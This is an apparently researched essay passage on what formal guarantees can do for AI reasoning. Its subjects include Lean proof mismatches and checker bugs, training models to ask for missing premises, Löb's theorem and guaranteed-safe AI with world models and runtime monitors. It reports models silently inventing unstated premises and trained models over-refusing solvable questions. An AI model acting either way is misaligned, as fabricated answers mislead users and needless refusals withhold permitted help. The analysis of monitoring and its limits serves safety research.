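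The formal theorem sometimes differs from the one in the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The theorem that Lean checked is still proved, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also showed that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary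 program ever stops, so no program can translate every text faithfully. People can still check the translation of one short statement, which is all they need to trust a theorem.

The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report. Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the false proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. de Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that the copy of nanoda that accepted it was outdated. On his account, a second checker helps if users keep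 it up to date.

Lean now also comes with a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof assumes a standard form of set theory is consistent, and that the software that compiles con-leche could still contain errors. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used the checker in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With several checkers available, a misworded theorem now seems a more likely source of error than a faulty checker.

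### Removing a needed premise

Mathematicians largely agree on their axioms, but most everyday questions come without an agreed set of premises. Someone has to turn a description in ordinary language into premises. If a language model does this, it may add a premise that nobody stated, and the proof checker would still accept a valid argument that relies on it.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem with missing premises. Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest, gaining 5 points for each correct answer and losing 2 for each wrong one, and scores 29. If x answers are correct, then 5x − 2(10 − x) = 29, so x = 7. The researchers removed the two point values. A model that still answers "seven" has made them up. If a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 7, the same score would mean that Olivia got nine right.

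A program builds such problems by working out which conditions the solution uses, removing or changing one, and rewriting the text so that it reads naturally. Tong and colleagues generated 120,000 problems for training and a separate set of 274 for testing, which three experts checked. They sorted responses into five kinds, which the table applies to Olivia's contest, with p for points gained and q for points lost.

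| Response | Example | Reward in training | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the values silently | "Seven" | −1 | 0 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 5 and 2 points, seven" | −0.3 | 25 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information" | 0.3 | 50 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "(29 + 10q)/(p + q)" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Asks | "How many points for each answer?" | 1 | 100 |

Only the first response is unsound. The second is true if read as "if the values are 5 and 2, then the answer is seven", and the formula follows from the remaining premises whatever the values are. The other four are ordered by usefulness, which depends on the situation. A question is of little use to someone who can't answer it, but a formula may still help.

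The researchers trained three models by reinforcement learning on problems, about 30% of which lacked a premise. They compared this with training on solvable problems alone and with training that rewarded only "I don't know" when a premise was missing. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of solvable school problems.

| Model | Test score, solvable problems only | Test score, "I don't know" training | Test score, new training | GSM8K, solvable problems only | GSM8K, new training |
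|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 84.2% | 81.4% |

The new training produced much higher scores than training on solvable problems alone, though it lowered scores on school problems by 2 to 4 percentage points. But a program that always abstained would score 50, so the models learned to refuse far more than they learned to ask. The researchers also used the same five categories to train and score the models, which favours their method over the alternatives.

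In a shorter run, increasing the share of training problems with a missing premise from 30% to 50% raised the test score from 43.8 to 53.2 but cut accuracy on GSM8K from 90.1% to 82.1%. Training on solvable problems alone lowered the test scores of the two Qwen models from 22.8 and 29.2 to the figures in the table, presumably because every training problem had an answer.

The researchers also tested nine existing models without further training. GPT-5 did best, with a score of only 20.1. Models have improved greatly since GPT-5 was released in 2025, so current ones may score higher.

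### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may fail to notice that a premise is missing, or notice and answer anyway. AbstentionBench (2025), a set of tests, showed that training models to reason at length could make them worse at abstaining. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separated the two failures by reading the models' intermediate reasoning as well as their final answers. They tested the models on mathematics problems that lacked a premise and on parts of AbstentionBench, including questions about medical diagnosis.

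The proposed Judge-Then-Solve method requires the model to first write down whether the question is answerable. If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. Training rewards correct answers, justified abstentions and final responses that match the initial judgement, and it penalises abstaining on a solvable question. A small extra reward favours shorter responses when the model fails to abstain.

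The table compares the original models, the same models with an instruction to check for missing information first, and the trained versions.

| Model | Version | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on solvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | instructed | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | trained | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
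| | instructed | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| | trained | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The original models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected the gap. After training, they abstained in over 99% of such cases. But training did not help the Qwen model detect more gaps than a simple instruction did, and the trained model still answered more than a quarter of the questions it should have declined, mostly because it had not detected the gap.

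Training lowered accuracy on solvable questions by 4 to 5 percentage points, partly because the models now refused some of them. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often users leave out something essential. If an unsupported answer does as much harm as losing a correct one, the trained models do better than the originals, based on the figures in the table, once about 7% of questions lack a needed premise. In medicine an unsupported answer may do much more harm, which would lower that percentage. The trained models also needed less computation on unanswerable questions, where their responses shrank from over 2,600 tokens (short pieces of text) to about 350.

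### Learning to stop and ask

Abstaining avoids a false answer but leaves the question open. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask for the missing premise and then finish the problem. They had observed that models often wrote something like "we need to know", then "let us assume", and calculated from an invented value.

They deleted one sentence containing a number from each of a set of mathematics problems and mixed these with an equal number of complete problems. The training went as follows:

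1. If the model asks for information when a premise is missing, it receives the deleted sentence and a reward, which halves with each turn it has waited.
2. If it then solves the problem, it receives a further reward.
3. If it tries to solve an incomplete problem without asking, it gets no reward and has to try again.
4. If it asks for information on a complete problem, it receives a penalty.

Without the penalty, the model could do well by always asking. The table shows the results on incomplete school problems. A problem counts as solved if the model eventually gives the right answer, after asking where necessary.

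| Model | Noticed the gap, before | Noticed the gap, after | Solved, before | Solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 90.8% | 1.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 88.0% | 20.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 96.5% | 41.3% | 72.8% |

Part of the gain doesn't require training. Telling the 3B model that information might be missing raised the share of problems it solved to 54.9%. Training it to imitate good responses raised the share to 62.7%, and having it learn from the consequences of its own choices raised it to 73.5%.

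Accuracy on complete problems rose with this method, unlike with the other two. On GSM8K the 1.5B model rose from 52.0% to 69.7% and the 3B model from 77.1% to 83.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to proceed makes a model reason more carefully. Practice is a simpler explanation, since half the training problems were complete and the models used for comparison had no such training. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that learning to ask, by itself, lowers accuracy on complete problems.

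These models were very small, and a correct request always got them exactly the missing sentence, whereas real users may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question. When the researchers mixed irrelevant remarks into the replies, the trained 1.5B model solved only 47.2% of problems, though this was still far above its 12.8% before training.

### Gathering the missing facts

A reasoner that can ask questions or order tests still has to decide which facts it needs. Gu and colleagues count a question as answerable if the available information determines a single answer. The three-block puzzle is therefore answerable even though one colour is missing, and a model that abstained would be wrong. Learning the colour wouldn't change the answer, so a reasoner only needs to ask for facts like Olivia's point values, where different values lead to different answers.

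A program can also check some of these decisions. To show that Olivia's problem lacks a premise, a language model could propose two complete versions of it, one with 5 and 2 points and one with 4 and 7. A checker would then confirm that both versions fit the stated facts but give different answers, seven and nine. This extends the propose-and-check design from proofs to abstentions, but it still depends on translating the problem faithfully.

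Medical diagnosis has no such check, but a system can still gather missing facts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, against 47%.

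These results are impressive for an open-ended task in which the reasoner has to find its own premises. Since the physicians could also ask questions and order tests, the difference doesn't show how much the system gained from choosing better questions and how much from interpreting the answers better. Real patients also forget symptoms, and real tests take time and are sometimes wrong. The system was still wrong in about one in six of the very hard cases, and no proof checker could have identified those errors, because a diagnosis rarely follows from the findings with certainty.

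## How far formal guarantees carry over to general intelligence

Medical diagnosis is one of many tasks in which the answer rarely follows from the available facts. Someone could accept every theorem about logic, learning and proof and still doubt that they help an agent that has to deal with whatever comes up. The doubt can take the form of a short argument:

1. Every guarantee is conditional: if its assumptions hold, errors stay within some limit.
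2. A general agent meets situations in which it cannot check the assumptions.
3. So in those situations, the guarantee does not tell the agent how reliable it is.

For example, the theorem that lets a visitor estimate how many birds in an aviary can fly does not let them estimate how many can fly on an unfamiliar island.

The first premise is correct even for logic, which guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. But some assumptions are much stronger than others. Inferring B from "A or B" and "not A" is valid on any island, while the estimate applies only to birds from the same population as the examples. The argument therefore depends mostly on what an agent can find out about its assumptions.

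### McDermott's doubts about deduction

An older objection is that deduction plays too small a part in useful reasoning for its guarantees to matter much. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had worked on logical methods, made this case in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) against the logicists, who write down what a machine should know as logical sentences and have it reason from them. For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it came to be empty is not making a deduction, because the fact that the cup is empty doesn't entail a particular cause.

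*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a draft reply from John McCarthy's files, quotes McDermott's complaint that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". It replies that we should ask which inferences a program can usefully make by deduction. People who have never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but deductive geometry lets a machine prove it. The draft acknowledges that turning each new part of the world into deductive mathematics has taken years of work.

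Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, gave an example of how an added premise can make an inference sound. Concluding from many green emeralds that all emeralds are green is induction, which is not sound. But if the knowledge base states that all emeralds have the same colour, one green emerald entails that they are all green. The risk of error then lies in the premise about a shared colour, which people can examine, rather than in the inference. Nilsson added that logicists regard sound inference as only one component of reasoning.

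Critics on the other side thought McDermott had been too gentle. In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) replied to Nilsson that logicists neglect analogy, reasoning from examples, and faulty but useful guesses that one corrects later. Doyle (1987) argued in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* that drawing an inference is an action, so an agent should judge whether it is worth the effort. Doyle still wanted designers to specify formally what an agent should do before they program it.

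*Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), also from McCarthy's files, argues that one can do something very like proving that a plan will work within a model of a situation, but that deciding whether the model fits the world also takes other kinds of reasoning. Suppose someone drops a barometer from a roof and it lands three seconds later. The formula ½gt² gives a height of about 44 metres, but it takes common sense to establish that the formula applies and that the barometer didn't hit a balcony on the way down.

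McDermott seems right that much useful reasoning isn't deduction. The replies show that deduction can still contribute to such reasoning, provided that something else supports the premises.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues on the website Meaningness that we can't establish premises about everyday things firmly enough for strict deduction. In an example adapted from McCarthy, a traveller knows that rowboats can cross rivers and that there is a rowboat on this river. It doesn't follow that the traveller can cross, because the oars may be missing, the boat may have a hole, the river may be full of hippos, and someone can always think of another exception.

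Chapman adds that probabilities help only with obstacles one can anticipate, and nobody assigns a probability in advance to finding the boat full of electric eels. This objection applies to calculations that consider each obstacle separately, but one can also count failures without listing their causes. If 3 of the last 1,000 crossings failed, the observed failure rate is 0.3% whether the cause was a leak or eels. PAC-semantics uses this kind of count, so changed conditions are a more serious threat to it than an incomplete list of obstacles.

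Nilsson replied that science also has the problem of endless exceptions. Physicists expect later discoveries to overturn some of their theories, and meanwhile use them successfully. Chapman agrees that people often reason well in practice. He says this is because they pretend to know all the relevant factors, which sometimes works, change the world to make it more predictable, and check their conclusions against reality. The traveller can walk down to the river and look at the boat. But waiting to check is a poor strategy when turning back would be difficult.

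### An agent smaller than its world

Looking more closely doesn't always help, because some assumptions fail for any agent that is part of the world it studies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, so she can't store an exact model of it, and a complete model would have to include Emmy and the model itself.

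A model can also change what it describes. For example, if the builders of an unfinished road see a map predicting its final route and deliberately build the road elsewhere, the map will be wrong whatever route it shows.

Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, is therefore unrealistic for Emmy. One guarantee of Bayesian learning still holds without it. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the learner assigns the whole series of observations at least 1/1,000 of its probability under that hypothesis. The learner can therefore never do much worse than its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be poor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be uncalibrated, and it may get causes wrong.

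An agent that eventually acted as well as possible in every environment would need no assumptions about its environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no agent can meet a strong version of this standard, even for computable environments. In some cases an agent can meet a weaker version, but no program can compute that agent's actions.

### Trusting one's own proofs

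A reasoner also relies on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that limits how far it can prove this. The theorem applies to systems of axioms and rules that can describe their own proofs, as standard arithmetic can. With □P for "the system can prove P", it states:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

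A system that could prove the general principle "everything this system proves is true" could also prove the special case "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system of this kind can't prove the general principle.

This limit still leaves an agent a lot of freedom:

- It can act on its proofs. An agent that has proved that a bridge will hold doesn't also need a proof that all its proofs are correct.
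- It can check another agent's proof line by line.
- It can adopt a stronger system with an extra axiom stating that everything the old system proves is true. If the old system was sound, so is the new one, but the new one can't prove its own soundness either.
- It can give its future conclusions a high probability, as a logical inductor does.

A proof of one's own soundness would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is sound.

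The theorem rules out a proof that justifies trusting an equally strong reasoner in advance. Suppose an agent wants to build a faster copy of itself, with the same axioms, and let the copy take any action it proves safe. To justify this by proof, the agent must show that whatever the copy proves safe is safe, and the obvious way to show this uses the principle that the agent can't prove. The agent could give the copy weaker axioms, but the copy would then have to give its own successor even weaker ones. Demski and Garrabrant call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The agent can avoid it by checking each of the copy's proofs, but the time this takes reduces the benefit of a faster copy.

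Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to a bad choice by valid steps. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 gives more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

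1. If P is provable, the agent will find the proof, given enough time, and take the $5.
2. P is then true. The first half is correct, and the second half counts as true in classical logic because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. The agent can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent takes the $5.

Every step is valid and P is true, but the agent ends up with $5 less than it could have had, so sound reasoning doesn't guarantee good decisions. The fault is in the agent's decision rule. To predict what would happen if the agent took the $10, the rule uses a statement that is true only because the agent won't take it.

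### The best program for a given machine

Perfect reasoning is an impossible standard for a real agent, so Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different one. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments. In symbols, the best program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M,

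where M is the machine, E is a set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected value of what happens when M runs l in those environments. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long scores badly, because it loses on time. A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best. The designer chooses the program, which spares the agent the endless task of working out how long to think about how long to think.

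One of their results concerns an agent that doesn't know its deadline but gets a signal when it arrives. The agent runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as the best program for the actual distribution of deadlines would on the original machine. One factor of two makes up for deadlines that fall between the planned ones, and the other for the time spent running earlier programs.

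Suppose the agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. On the faster machine, it produces the 0.2 answer after 0.5 seconds and the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, no program could produce the 0.7 answer before 7 seconds.

This partly answers the sceptic, because it replaces an assumption about deadlines with a constant factor in speed. The definition still requires a set of environments with probabilities. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist, notes that it isn't obvious which problems a designer should expect, and that finding the best program for them is usually intractable. Russell and Subramanian themselves considered it too restrictive to assume a fixed distribution, because an agent that learns may change the situations it meets later. The best available program may also make many mistakes.

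### Proofs relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to state the assumptions about the environment explicitly and prove safety from them. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. For example, it may forbid the system to copy itself to other computers.
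- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a proved limit on the probability that it doesn't.

When the paper came out, commenters on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that the proof no longer shows that the system is safe if the real world differs from the world model. The authors replied that a model needn't be perfectly accurate to be useful, as with the proofs engineers use for aircraft controllers. A monitor could also check for signs that the model is wrong and switch the system to a safe mode.

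Another objection was that nobody knows how to write the specification. One commenter asked what rule would let an AI radically change a person's ideas without driving them insane. The reply was to start with narrower tasks, such as robots that install solar panels without harming animals and talk to people only through a fixed script. A very cautious system might also do nothing at all, which was acknowledged in the reply as the most likely way for the plan to fail. The narrower tasks seem feasible, but such robots are far from general agents.

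Later work has helped most with the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that better automated theorem proving would make them easier, and AI agents can now write formal proofs millions of lines long. The world model and the specification remain harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

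*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of formal verification for agents based on language models. Programs that translate instructions into formal specifications usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof may establish the wrong property. Monitoring agents while they run was the most mature method and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but it gives guarantees only for the next step or few. In one study, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's flight and a monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight.

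*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions don't show that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a program can verify. The agent could then detect and correct departures from its specification as it runs. The proposal builds on methods that can measure the error the simpler version introduces.

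*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any sound verifier based on a fixed formal system must leave some safe cases uncertified, however much computing power it has, because those cases contain more information than the system can handle. Such a verifier will therefore refuse some safe actions, but it won't approve unsafe ones as long as its assumptions hold.

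### Which guarantees survive in new situations

The sceptic's conclusion is too strong if "cannot check" means only that the agent lacks certainty. Suppose an agent has good evidence that an assumption is 90% likely to hold, and a guarantee limits errors to 5% when it does. By the sum bound, the overall error rate is at most 15%. But if the agent has no evidence about the assumption, the guarantee gives it no useful limit on its overall error rate.

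| Guarantee | Assumption | In a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion of a valid proof is true if its premises are | none about the world | unchanged |
| A Bayesian learner does nearly as well as its best hypothesis | none about the world | unchanged, but the best hypothesis may be poor |
| A rule fails no more often than a limit estimated from examples | new cases come from the same distribution | holds while the distribution stays the same, which a monitor can test |
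| A statement missing from the records is false | the records are complete | holds where someone has confirmed that they are |
| A system is safe relative to its world model | the model is accurate enough | holds while the model fits, which a monitor can partly test |
| A general rule with no visible counterexamples is usually true | counterexamples are not hidden | lost if the agent can't tell whether they are hidden |
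| Forecasts approach the truth | a true model is on the list | lost if there is none |

The argument fails for the first two rows, because there is nothing about the world to check. It succeeds for the last two whenever the agent has no independent evidence for the assumption. In the example of the hidden red squirrels, further data of the same kind wouldn't help.

For the three rows in between, the answer depends on how well the agent can monitor the assumption. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, notes that nothing in a knowledge base shows where its coverage ends unless its maintainer declares what it covers. With such a declaration, a program can recognise a question outside that coverage and decline to answer. Zappa's system for doing this has not yet been built.

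Changes in the world can take time to detect. Suppose a rule normally fails in 5% of cases, and a monitor raises an alarm if at least 7 of the next 50 cases fail. If conditions change and the failure rate rises to 20%, the monitor has about a 90% chance of raising the alarm, but about ten of the 50 cases will fail. That many failures may be acceptable for sorting post, but not for prescribing drugs. If a single failure would be a disaster, the monitor has to detect the change before anything goes wrong.

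The agent also needs something safe to do when the alarm sounds. A robot installing solar panels can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft's safe mode has to keep it flying, and proving that it will requires further assumptions.
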